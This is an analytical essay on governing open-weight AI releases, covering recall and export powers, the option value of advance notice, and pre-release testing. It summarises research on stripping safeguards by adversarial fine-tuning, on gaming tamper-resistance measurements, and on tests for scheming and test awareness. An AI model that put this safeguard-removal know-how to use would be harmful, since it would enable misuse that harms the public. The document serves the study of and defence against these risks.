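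Peng's claim is also too strong. Many people who would misuse a model are neither skilled nor determined, and 10a Labs found that applications multiplied once installation became easy, which suggests that inconvenience would deter some of them. How much a ban would help depends on the kind of harm. Removing most casual users would prevent much of the harm from fraud, harassment or crude cyberattacks, where the danger comes from volume. But to prevent one capable group from making a biological weapon, a ban would have to stop the people best able to get round it.

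Computer security is an awkward case for MacCarthy, because defenders use these models too. According to Tse and colleagues, open weights benefit defenders, who can inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own systems when they look for vulnerabilities or respond to an attack. Under a ban, hospitals and banks would delete their copies while criminal groups kept theirs. Peng's objection is strongest here. A government that discovered a dangerous cyber capability in a published model might reasonably leave the model available and focus on fixing the systems that the capability threatens.

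### Export law stops at publication

Once a model's weights are published, the US government also loses most of its legal power to control their export. With few exceptions, export regulations do not apply to unclassified technology or software that its owner has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A developer therefore normally needs no licence to publish weights, and nobody normally needs one to share them afterwards. The Commerce Department could at least argue that access to Fable 5, a hosted model, was an export. This exclusion would have ruled out that argument if Anthropic had put the same weights on Hugging Face.

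In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote the first export controls on model weights and kept the exclusion for published weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold above almost everything then on the market. The Commerce Department said the economic and social benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at the time.

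The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would need to steal it. Each strong open-weight release would therefore have exempted some closed models from control, and the department could not have restored those controls by persuading the developer to take its weights down. The rule never had much practical effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

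The government could narrow the exclusion, as it has for files that let a machine produce a working gun, which stay under export control even when posted online. A similar exception for weights would have most effect before publication, while only the developer has them. An article in Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to verify their users, which would destroy the open access that makes the models useful, and would do little about domestic misuse. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections in case they do.

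Governments can also target the developer instead of the model. In July 2026, Uren expected the United States to add some Chinese technology companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). Uren also reported that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions, possibly including open-weight models. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips for its next model, but people who already have its last one can keep using it. Chinese restrictions could be more effective because Beijing can stop a Chinese developer from publishing at all, though they would come too late for models already released.

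### What the European Union could recall

The European Union is unusual in having an explicit power of this kind. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over these models since August 2026.

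The vocabulary comes from product safety law, under which the maker of a faulty toaster stops selling it, tells customers to stop using it and takes the toasters back. The Act similarly defines recall of an AI system as getting it back to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The provider of a hosted model can disable its use in an afternoon. A developer of open weights could take down its official page, end its own hosted service in Europe and ask users to delete their copies, but it cannot force them to.

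The Act gives authorities a second route, through the businesses that build on the model. National regulators can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk, so a bank or software company in the EU might have to remove a dangerous open model from its products. A company that significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks can also become a provider with its own duties. The rules do not bind people who use an AI system only for personal, non-professional purposes, and they have little effect on people outside Europe who offer nothing there. A European recall could therefore remove a model from much of the legitimate business in a large market, which is more than Meta or Microsoft managed, but every private copy would still work.

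### Licences, liability and criminal law

Licences reach a similar group of businesses. A company with lawyers and customers will usually avoid a model whose terms forbid what it wants to do. But Tse and colleagues note that people who re-upload an altered model do not reliably keep the original's restrictions on use, so later users may never see them. Enforcement also depends on the terms the developer chose at release. Meta could object to copies of LLaMA because it had never given the public permission to share them, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all. Microsoft could not object to copies of WizardLM-2 on the same ground, because it had given that permission.

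The prospect of being held liable for harm could make a developer more careful before its next release, or persuade a hosting company to remove a model it knows is dangerous. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet settled who is responsible when one person publishes a model, another removes its safeguards and a third uses the result to hurt someone. Even clear rules would do little to deter an anonymous uploader or a criminal with no assets.

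Criminal law does apply to that person. Fraud, hacking and making biological weapons are crimes whatever software the offender used. But the police usually act after the harm, and they first have to find the offender. The provider of a hosted model may have records that help them, while a private copy may leave no records outside the offender's own computer.

| Lever | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
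|---|---|---|
| Removal by hosting sites | People who get models from mainstream sites and tools | Anyone who already has a copy or uses BitTorrent or a site abroad |
| Rules for inference providers | Their customers | People who run the model themselves |
| Controls on chips and cloud computing | Users of very large models, mainly foreign companies | Users of small models and owners of enough hardware |
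| Export controls on weights | The developer, before publication | Everyone, after publication |
| EU withdrawal or recall | The provider and businesses active in the EU | Private users and people outside the EU |
| Licences and liability | Companies with a reputation and assets to lose | Anonymous users and uploaders |
| Criminal law | Offenders whom the police can identify and arrest | Offenders who stay hidden or have a state's protection |

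A government therefore has some leverage over an open-weight model besides notice before release. After publication it can still influence most businesses and many casual users, and it can make the largest models expensive to use. But almost nothing in the table would work against a capable group that has saved the weights, owns the machines to run them and is willing to break the law. A government can still investigate such a group or defend its likely targets, as it could if the group had no AI model, but it can no longer take the model away.

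## Why would irreversibility make advance notice worth more?

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Economists have studied irreversible decisions, mostly about land, since the 1970s. Their main result is that waiting before such a decision has extra value if useful information will arrive in the meantime.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), worked out this result. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. The planners can leave a forest standing this year and still clear it next year, but they cannot put it back once they have cleared it. If a survey next year will show how valuable the forest is, the planners can act on it only if the forest is still standing.

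The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Analysts easily overlook this value because a conventional cost-benefit study replaces each uncertain outcome with its average and compares the averages. Henry proved that this shortcut leads planners to make irreversible decisions too often, even when they are not risk-averse.

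Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning for two periods. Planners who settle next year's choice today have to pick whichever course is better on average. Planners who wait for the survey can pick whichever course turns out to be better. With E standing for the average over all possible outcomes, the difference is:

option value = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear])

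The option value is never negative, because a planner who has seen the survey can still choose what they would have chosen without it. In an invented example, clearing the forest is worth 5, and keeping it is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Both choices are worth 5 on average, so planners who decide today expect 5. Those who wait for the survey will keep the forest if it is worth 10 and clear it if it is worth 0, so they expect 7.5, which makes the option value 2.5.

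Acting now can still be right when the option value of waiting is positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treat that value as a kind of tax on acting now, and a sufficiently profitable project is worth starting despite it. By the same logic, a developer should publish weights at once if the expected benefits are large and the suspected dangers are small.

Waiting does not always have option value. OECD points out that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce the uncertainty, and Fisher notes that the information has value only because the decision maker is free to postpone the project. Advance notice therefore has option value only if tests could find a problem and someone would hold back the model if they did. In the land example, one planner both gathers the information and makes the decision, but with advance notice a government may run the tests while the developer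 decides whether to release the model.

### An invented example

A made-up example shows how much difference a recall can make. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden hazard that causes 1 unit of harm to society each week for as long as people use the model. If the developer offers the model through an API, it notices the harm and withdraws the model after 5 weeks. If it publishes the weights, people keep using the model for 52 weeks.

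Now suppose the developer gives notice and waits four weeks while testers examine the model. If the model has a hazard, the testers have a 50% chance of finding it, and if they find it, the developer cancels the release. Each week of waiting is a loss of 0.1 units.

| | API deployment | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without a wait | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 52 = 5.2 |
| Harm avoided by the wait | 0.25 | 2.6 |
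| Cost of the wait | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Net gain from the wait | −0.15 | 2.2 |

The hazard, the testers and the downside of waiting are the same in both columns. But withdrawing the hosted model after five weeks prevents 47 of the 52 weeks of harm, so waiting before release could prevent at most five more. The open-weight model can't be withdrawn, so waiting is the only chance to prevent any of the harm.

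The table leaves out the benefits that a cancelled release would have brought. If those are also worth 0.1 units a week, counting them reduces the gain by 0.26 units for the weights and by 0.025 for the hosted model, which changes neither result.

Even quite poor tests justify waiting to release the weights, because testers need to find the hazard only about 8% of the time, compared with 80% for the hosted model. If they find it half the time, waiting is worthwhile for the weights when the chance of a hazard is above about 1.5%, and for the hosted model when it is above 16%.

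These results depend heavily on how long the harm lasts. If a hosted model's provider took more than eight weeks to withdraw it, the wait would be worthwhile for that model too. This could happen if the provider disputed the danger, as the US government says Anthropic did with Fable 5. If thieves took a hosted model's weights, the right-hand column would describe it better than the left. If defenders could repair the threatened systems within eight weeks of an open-weight release, the wait would no longer be worthwhile.

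### When the wait gains nothing

The example assumes that a bad test result stops the release. If the developer releases the weights whatever the result, waiting prevents no release and the saving of 2.6 units disappears. Notice would still make up for the losses from delaying the weights if a warning had just over a 15% chance of convincing the developer not to release them.

Preparation could also justify the wait. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) counts this as a separate reason to go slowly, since time allows researchers and lawmakers to reduce a technology's harm as well as learn about it. If the testers find the hazard half the time and the government can use their warning to cut the harm by a little over 15%, waiting is worthwhile for the open-weight model even though the release goes ahead. For the hosted model, even preparations that removed all the harm would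 save only 0.25 units, which is less than the loss from waiting. A government without a veto therefore still has more reason to want notice of an open-weight release than of a hosted one.

A hazard that appears only when very many people use the model is a harder problem, because four weeks of testing would miss it. Fisher and Hanemann call such cases *dependent learning*, meaning that the irreversible act itself produces the information. Their example is oil off the Californian coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough oil to sell. If people can learn only by acting, irreversibility no longer favours waiting, and the case for at least some development is stronger. But they think this is uncommon when the uncertainty is about environmental damage, since scientists can usually study a forest without anyone clearing it.

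*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) applies the same distinction to AI. In Gans's model, AI may turn out to be harmful, and a planner chooses how widely people adopt it in each of two periods.

| How the planner learns of harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From laboratory tests | No change | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit; otherwise no change |
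| From real-world use | Faster | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit; faster for some planners who expect a net loss |

The entries compare the best first-period adoption rate with the best rate if the planner could learn nothing. Laboratory tests justify delay only when adoption is irreversible. If the planner can reverse adoption, AI can go into use while the tests continue, and the planner can act on the results when they arrive. The invented example shows the same pattern, although Gans assumes that reversal leaves no lasting harm, which is too optimistic for hosted models.

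His results for real-world use are harder to apply to open weights, because the planner in his model can allow a small amount of adoption to learn from it, whereas a developer that publishes weights no longer controls how many people use them. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator who doesn't know what a company knows or wants gets the best worst-case result from a limit on how fast the technology can grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A hosting company can comply with such a limit by admitting customers gradually, but a developer of open weights can no longer comply once it has published them.

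However, the developer could host the model before releasing its weights. In the invented example, suppose that tests always miss the hazard but five weeks of mass use reveal it. Hosting the model for those five weeks, and publishing the weights only if nothing goes wrong, reduces the expected harm from 5.2 units to 0.5. The loss from delaying the weights is at most 0.5 units. Hosting would not reveal hazards that appear only once someone removes the model's safeguards. To find those, testers would have to remove the safeguards themselves.

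Finally, waiting has no benefit if people who would misuse the model already have an equally good substitute. Cancelling the release would then prevent no harm, and the four-week wait would be a net loss of 0.4 units. An imperfect substitute has to be quite close to make waiting a net loss. In the example, waiting to release the weights is worthwhile until other models could do about 85% of the same harm.

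### Who does a delay hold back?

So far the example has treated everyone who might misuse the model as one group with the same alternatives. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from opportunists who would use whatever is easy to get. The third group is the many defenders who could use the model to protect themselves and others. Commey compares four ways of releasing a model that all three groups would find useful.

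| Policy | What the developer does | Irreversible loss | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Hosts the model or restricts who can get it | 0 | −1.459 |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders the model, then publishes safeguarded weights | 0.38, discounted for the delay | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes at once, with removable safeguards | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes at once, with few safeguards | 0.52 | −1.955 |

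The numbers are illustrative assumptions and the results that follow from them, so only their relative sizes mean anything. For each policy, Commey adds up the benefits minus the harm over time, giving less weight to later years, and then subtracts a single irreversible loss:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the flow of benefits, H is the flow of harm and ρ is the discount rate, set at 0.35 a year. The last term, I, is the irreversible loss, which covers only the expected losses that persist because nobody can recall the copies. Ordinary misuse counts in H. For controlled access, I is zero in the baseline, but Commey also tries positive values because a provider could suffer a theft or come under political control.

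Sophisticated attackers might get a similar capability by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model, buying resold access or downloading a rival's model. Commey combines these routes into a *substitution rate*, the rate at which an actor without the model obtains something good enough to replace it. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43.

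If these rates were right, restricting the model would hold back defenders longer than the attackers it was meant to stop. After a year, a sophisticated attacker would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, compared with 50% for a defender. Publishing the weights would then add more to the defender's expected capability, if both found the model equally useful. The result reverses in one of Commey's examples, where defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers do and publication adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'.

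Opportunists complicate the argument for publication because they have few other ways to get the capability, so releasing the weights gives them almost all of it. Safeguards that an expert can remove may still deter some opportunists, and in the baseline these safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. They would become less effective as versions without the safeguards spread.

Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute for the model. Withholding the model from the public then leaves the state's capability unchanged and deprives defenders of a useful tool. Withholding it can still be right if that prevents enough opportunistic misuse or a large enough irreversible loss. At the baseline discount rate, a one-time loss of 0.38 units is equivalent to 0.133 units of harm every year.

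### How long does a head start need to be?

The planner in Commey's model sets the length of the defender-first window in advance and learns nothing about the danger during it. The developer publishes when the window closes. The model therefore includes no option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. It measures the value of preparation, which is the only benefit of notice if nobody will stop the release.

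A window gives defenders a real head start only if they have their protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish this work, λ the rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute, and τ the length of the window. Commey assumes that both rates are constant and independent of each other. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at time t is then e^(−λt), and the chance that defenders finish in a very short interval dt around that time is μe^(−μt)dt. Multiplying the two gives the chance that defenders finish at that moment and are ahead. Adding up these chances from the start of the window to its end gives the probability of a head start:

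P = ∫₀^τ μe^(−(μ+λ)t) dt = μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the probability that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The bracketed expression is the probability that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

The baseline rates are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 a year. The table shows the formula's results at these rates, and then with each rate doubled in turn.

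| Length of window | Baseline rates | Defenders twice as fast | Attackers twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18% | 33% | 17% |
| 90 days | 42% | 65% | 38% |
| 180 days | 59% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 year | 70% | 84% | 56% |
| No limit | 72% | 84% | 57% |

Thirty and ninety days have both appeared in US policy as notice periods. In a 30-day window, doubling the attackers' speed hardly matters, because they are unlikely to find a substitute that soon at either speed, but doubling the defenders' speed nearly doubles the chance of success. A government that can get only a month of notice would therefore gain most by having defenders ready to start work on the first day. It would also have to let them use the model, or at least tell them what its tests found, because testing in secret gives hospitals and banks no head start.

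The formula probably overstates the value of short windows. A rate of 2.5 a year means that defenders need 146 days on average, but a constant rate also means that defenders who are still working are as likely to finish on any given day as they were on the first. Real defenders have to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and get people to install it, and they can rarely skip a step. If the work usually took five months, hardly any would finish in 30 days. The formula also describes a single typical defender, but a window long enough for a bank may be too short for many small hospitals.

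A long window can fail too. In an example from Commey, defenders work at a rate of 0.5 a year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year. A one-year window then has an 11% chance of giving defenders a head start, and making it longer adds almost nothing. If attackers have a substitute from the beginning, the chance is zero.

The formula does not depend on how a model is released, so a month's notice gives defenders the same chance of finishing before a hosted launch as before an open-weight one. But if they are not ready by launch, only the provider of a hosted model can still hold attackers back while defenders catch up.

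*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race between attackers and defenders in more detail. Each week, defenders try to find a flaw, write a patch, test it or release it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it everywhere. Attackers have a shorter path because they need only find the flaw and write a working exploit, or work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Better AI speeds up both sides. When both use the same model, attacks become more frequent as the model improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, while defenders' losses barely fall.

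Giving defenders the better model first helps them. For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues estimate that the best exclusive window for defenders lasts 24 weeks and reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 a week to 0.27. With one vulnerability to defend instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. These lengths are approximate, as they acknowledge, because they had to choose how heavily to penalize delay and took their estimates of each side's success rates from five AI-simulated experts. When they varied those estimates, some window still beat immediate release in 80% to 95% of simulations. But they assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the window closes, and a rival could publish an equivalent model sooner, since open models trail closed ones by only months.

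### How much do the assumptions matter?

With Commey's baseline numbers, the defender-first window does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. The best window length is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation.

Other assumptions favour other policies. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights were the best policy in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right. In 118 of the 642 combinations where the defender-first window was best, it led by less than 0.01 units of welfare.

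The shares depend heavily on the range of values Commey allowed for each input. With narrower ranges, controlled access won only 7.7% of the time. With wider ranges, it won 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%, and the defender-first window's share fell to about 24%. Someone defending or attacking open release could get a more favourable percentage just by choosing different ranges.

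Within the main set of combinations, the harm from opportunistic misuse had one of the largest effects. Controlled access won 2.5% of the time when that harm was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest. The share won by controlled access fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of wider access increased. The attackers' substitution rate, which was the reason for building the model, had a smaller effect, reducing that share from 25.3% to 12.9%.

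Commey's results are less informative about the irreversible loss, although the case for notice depends heavily on it. Commey did vary how much more irreversible loss minimally restricted weights cause than safeguarded ones. Increasing this difference cut the share won by minimally restricted weights from 11.4% to 2.2% and left the share won by controlled access almost unchanged, so most of the lost wins went to the two policies that still end in publication. But the loss from safeguarded weights never exceeded 0.65 units in the main set, or 0.90 in the wider one. Someone who thinks a published model could help a group start a pandemic would use a far larger number, and if that number is large enough, controlled access wins at any substitution rate.

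The model doesn't show which number is right, and nobody has measured most of its other inputs either. Commey lists six quantities that a release review would need, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. Commey wants developers to start recording such information with each release, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the defenders who got a model early used it to protect anyone.

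## What can testing before release reveal about an open-weight model?

Testers can examine a hosted model roughly as customers will use it. But anyone can alter published weights, so testers who examine only the original files are testing a model that many users will never run.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher on AI governance, uses this difference to defend exempting open-weight models from the US review. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), he argues that a federal test of the original release could become obsolete within days and still leave users thinking that the government had approved the model. If he is right, even early notice of an open-weight release would help a government very little.

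### Testing the altered model

His objection is sound if testers examine only the model as released, as many developers have done. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that developers have tended to estimate the harm from an open-weight release by reporting how often the model refuses unsafe requests. That rate doesn't show how the model will behave once someone has trained it to stop refusing.

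But testers can make the alterations themselves. In adversarial fine-tuning, they train the model further, as an attacker might, and then test it. They first train it to stop refusing, which reveals what it could already do. They may then train it on tasks from a dangerous field, such as biology or hacking, to find out how much better an attacker could make it at them. Tse and colleagues call this kind of worst-case testing a necessary step before an open-weight release. They explain that ordinary tests set only a lower limit on the worst a model could do, while tests of altered versions give a closer estimate of the upper limit.

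Before release, a reviewer can estimate how dangerous a realistic attacker could make the model, instead of having to test each of the thousands of variants that follow. That estimate stays useful as long as the assumptions about the attacker hold.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The most detailed published study of this kind is OpenAI's, on gpt-oss-120b. Chief executive Sam Altman postponed the model's launch on 11 July 2025, days before it was due. He said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", because weights can't be pulled back once they are out (Gizmodo, 2025). OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

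Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained a near-final version of gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers the trainer wants. Rewarding compliance brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making the model noticeably worse at science questions. They then trained one specialised version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden text.

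The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time, on three of the four internal tests, and beat it by one point on the fourth. It also fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

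The hacking version hardly improved. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks it failed every exercise unless the testers gave it hints. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches, and more practice at hacking did not fix these problems.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would add to what attackers could already download. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model at biology, but on most tests at least one existing model came close. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the existing models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add.

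The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss also fell within weeks, while testing was under way, although the model itself was no less capable. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested the model's biology skills for OpenAI, had used DeepSeek's R1 as the open-model baseline. Then two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step.

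OpenAI had three outside reviewers check its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. METR (2025) says OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. At first the reviewers saw a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests on an altered version of o4-mini, a different OpenAI model.

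The review improved the study. For example, OpenAI added training on laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes because METR pointed out that the first round of biology data did not resemble the most important test. But the reviewers did not repeat the experiment. METR also complained that OpenAI never published the criteria for its "High" threshold. Outsiders could therefore judge how well OpenAI had tested the model, but not whether its rule for stopping a release was sensible.

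### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Few developers followed OpenAI's example. In March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines reported some adversarial fine-tuning of Inkling, which it released on 15 July 2026, and of the smaller Inkling-Small.

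Four outside organisations tested Thinking Machines' Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model had detected it was being tested. Thinking Machines reports that none of them found a capability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also reports that those that examined safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models.

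Thinking Machines then trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests of dangerous knowledge. These versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to other open models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's. The company describes training the models to comply, but not to get better at biology or hacking. Its tests therefore measure what someone gets by removing the refusals, and are less informative about what a determined team could build in a few months. The company also gives no scores with its conclusions, and does not say how much training the altered versions received or how long the outsiders had. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from US laboratories. A government reviewer could have asked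 for the missing details before release, when the answers could still have affected the decision.

### Can safeguards survive alteration?

Reviewers could rely on a reassuring test result for longer if the safeguards were hard to remove. Casper and colleagues find that inventors of new defences often report resistance to thousands of hostile training examples, but that even the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) when other researchers attack them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) adds that safeguards that suppress harmful answers but leave the knowledge in the model are vulnerable even to attacks simpler than fine-tuning.

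In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but knew much less about the filtered topics. They then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens, or word fragments, of the kind of material they had removed, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted relearning it, for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

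This protection has two large gaps. A filtered model answered well when testers gave it a passage containing the answer, so a user with a search tool could supply much of what the filter had removed. The fine-tuning was also inexpensive. Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with what other safeguards withstand, but it took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. An attacker would also need suitable texts.

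Filtering can also fail if it removes too little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found no sign that this made the model worse at biology than o4-mini, whose training data was not filtered this way.

One study from autumn 2026 supports filtering, and another improves on it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and no worse at others, and the effect was greater in larger models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also suppressed the model's knowledge of medicine while it was training on filtered text. Their billion-weight model then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning to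 catch up with an unfiltered model as it would have needed after filtering alone.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute what such figures prove. They took the models from *Deep Ignorance* and applied a preparation step that took little compute and left the models' answers unchanged. The filtered model then relearned biology almost as quickly as the unfiltered one.

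| Model after 293 steps of fine-tuning | Correct on the training questions | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with the preparation | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, prepared so as to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The last row is more troubling for a reviewer because Rosati and colleagues made an unfiltered model look about as resistant as a filtered one without removing any of its knowledge. They also prove that measuring how much information about a subject remains in the weights cannot, by itself, guarantee that the model will relearn the subject slowly. In one of their constructions, the model holds no such information but relearns the subject in a single step.

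They ran each attack only three times and for 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study, and the filtered model still trailed on new questions. So filtering may still slow attackers. But a developer could get a good score for durability without making its model safer, and Glarou and Jaggi's result is open to the same doubt until someone attacks their model in a similar way. Researchers also haven't agreed on a standard set of attacks. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, reports that researchers use different attacks, assumptions and measures. For now, a reviewer should assume that a capable attacker will remove the safeguards, and should treat filtering as a delay of unknown length.

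### What a reassuring result leaves out

The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). The same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model, might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

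Zhang complains that developers often describe the attacker only vaguely. A test that assumes a lone amateur is of little use for judging what a state agency could do. Zhang wants testers to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they begin.

OpenAI did specify its attacker, but its study still left gaps. Wallace and colleagues gave the model only basic tools, a browser and a terminal. Other researchers have had better results with scaffolding, which is software that tracks a long task and divides it among several copies of a model. The team did not combine gpt-oss with other models or put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Their hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. METR points out that nobody asked it about better-funded groups. For example, a biology start-up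 might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which others could then misuse.

Testers cannot try tools that do not exist yet, but anyone who downloads the weights can combine them with new software later. Oktenli is therefore right that a reassuring result becomes outdated, though this should happen more slowly if the testers have already modified the model as thoroughly as a capable attacker would. A finding of danger does not become outdated in the same way, because new tools can add to what a model makes possible and nobody can recall the copies. A government wants notice mainly to find such dangers. It can limit false reassurance by stating the test's date, the attacker it assumed and the tools it used, or by giving no public verdict.

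### What a reviewer would need

Reviewers need a version close to the final model before they can run these tests, so a notice giving only the model's name, size and launch date would not be enough. Wallace and colleagues could use a near-final version because its capabilities were similar to those of the released model. Tse and colleagues propose retesting the affected parts if the developer later changes the training data, the training methods or the tools the model can use.

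Reviewers also need permission to fine-tune the model, because prompting it would mostly test whether it refuses requests. They could fine-tune it on the developer's servers without creating another copy for someone to steal. But Tse and colleagues think audits of open-weight models require full access to the weights and the model's internal activity, since attackers can edit weights directly as well as retrain them. A secure room at the developer's offices might provide that access while reducing the risk of theft.

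Computing power and expertise are harder to supply. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the gpt-oss experiments because few organisations outside the major AI laboratories have the infrastructure and skill. A government could build that capacity, or require the developer to pay for the computing.

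It could also let the developer do the fine-tuning and hand over the altered model. OpenAI has given outside testers in biology and cybersecurity versions of its hosted models without the usual safeguards. This is much cheaper, but a developer that wants to release its model has little reason to make the altered version as dangerous as it can. Reviewers would need to see the training data, the amount of computing used and enough of the results to tell whether the developer had really tried. They should also agree with the developer beforehand on what result would count as dangerous. METR could not get OpenAI to disclose this.

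### Is 30 days enough?

The US executive order allows the government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that developers and their partners sometimes have to test models under significant time constraints, but few publish how long testing took. The available figures all come from developers and researchers, not governments.

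| Work | Published duration |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss, from the announced delay to release | 25 days |
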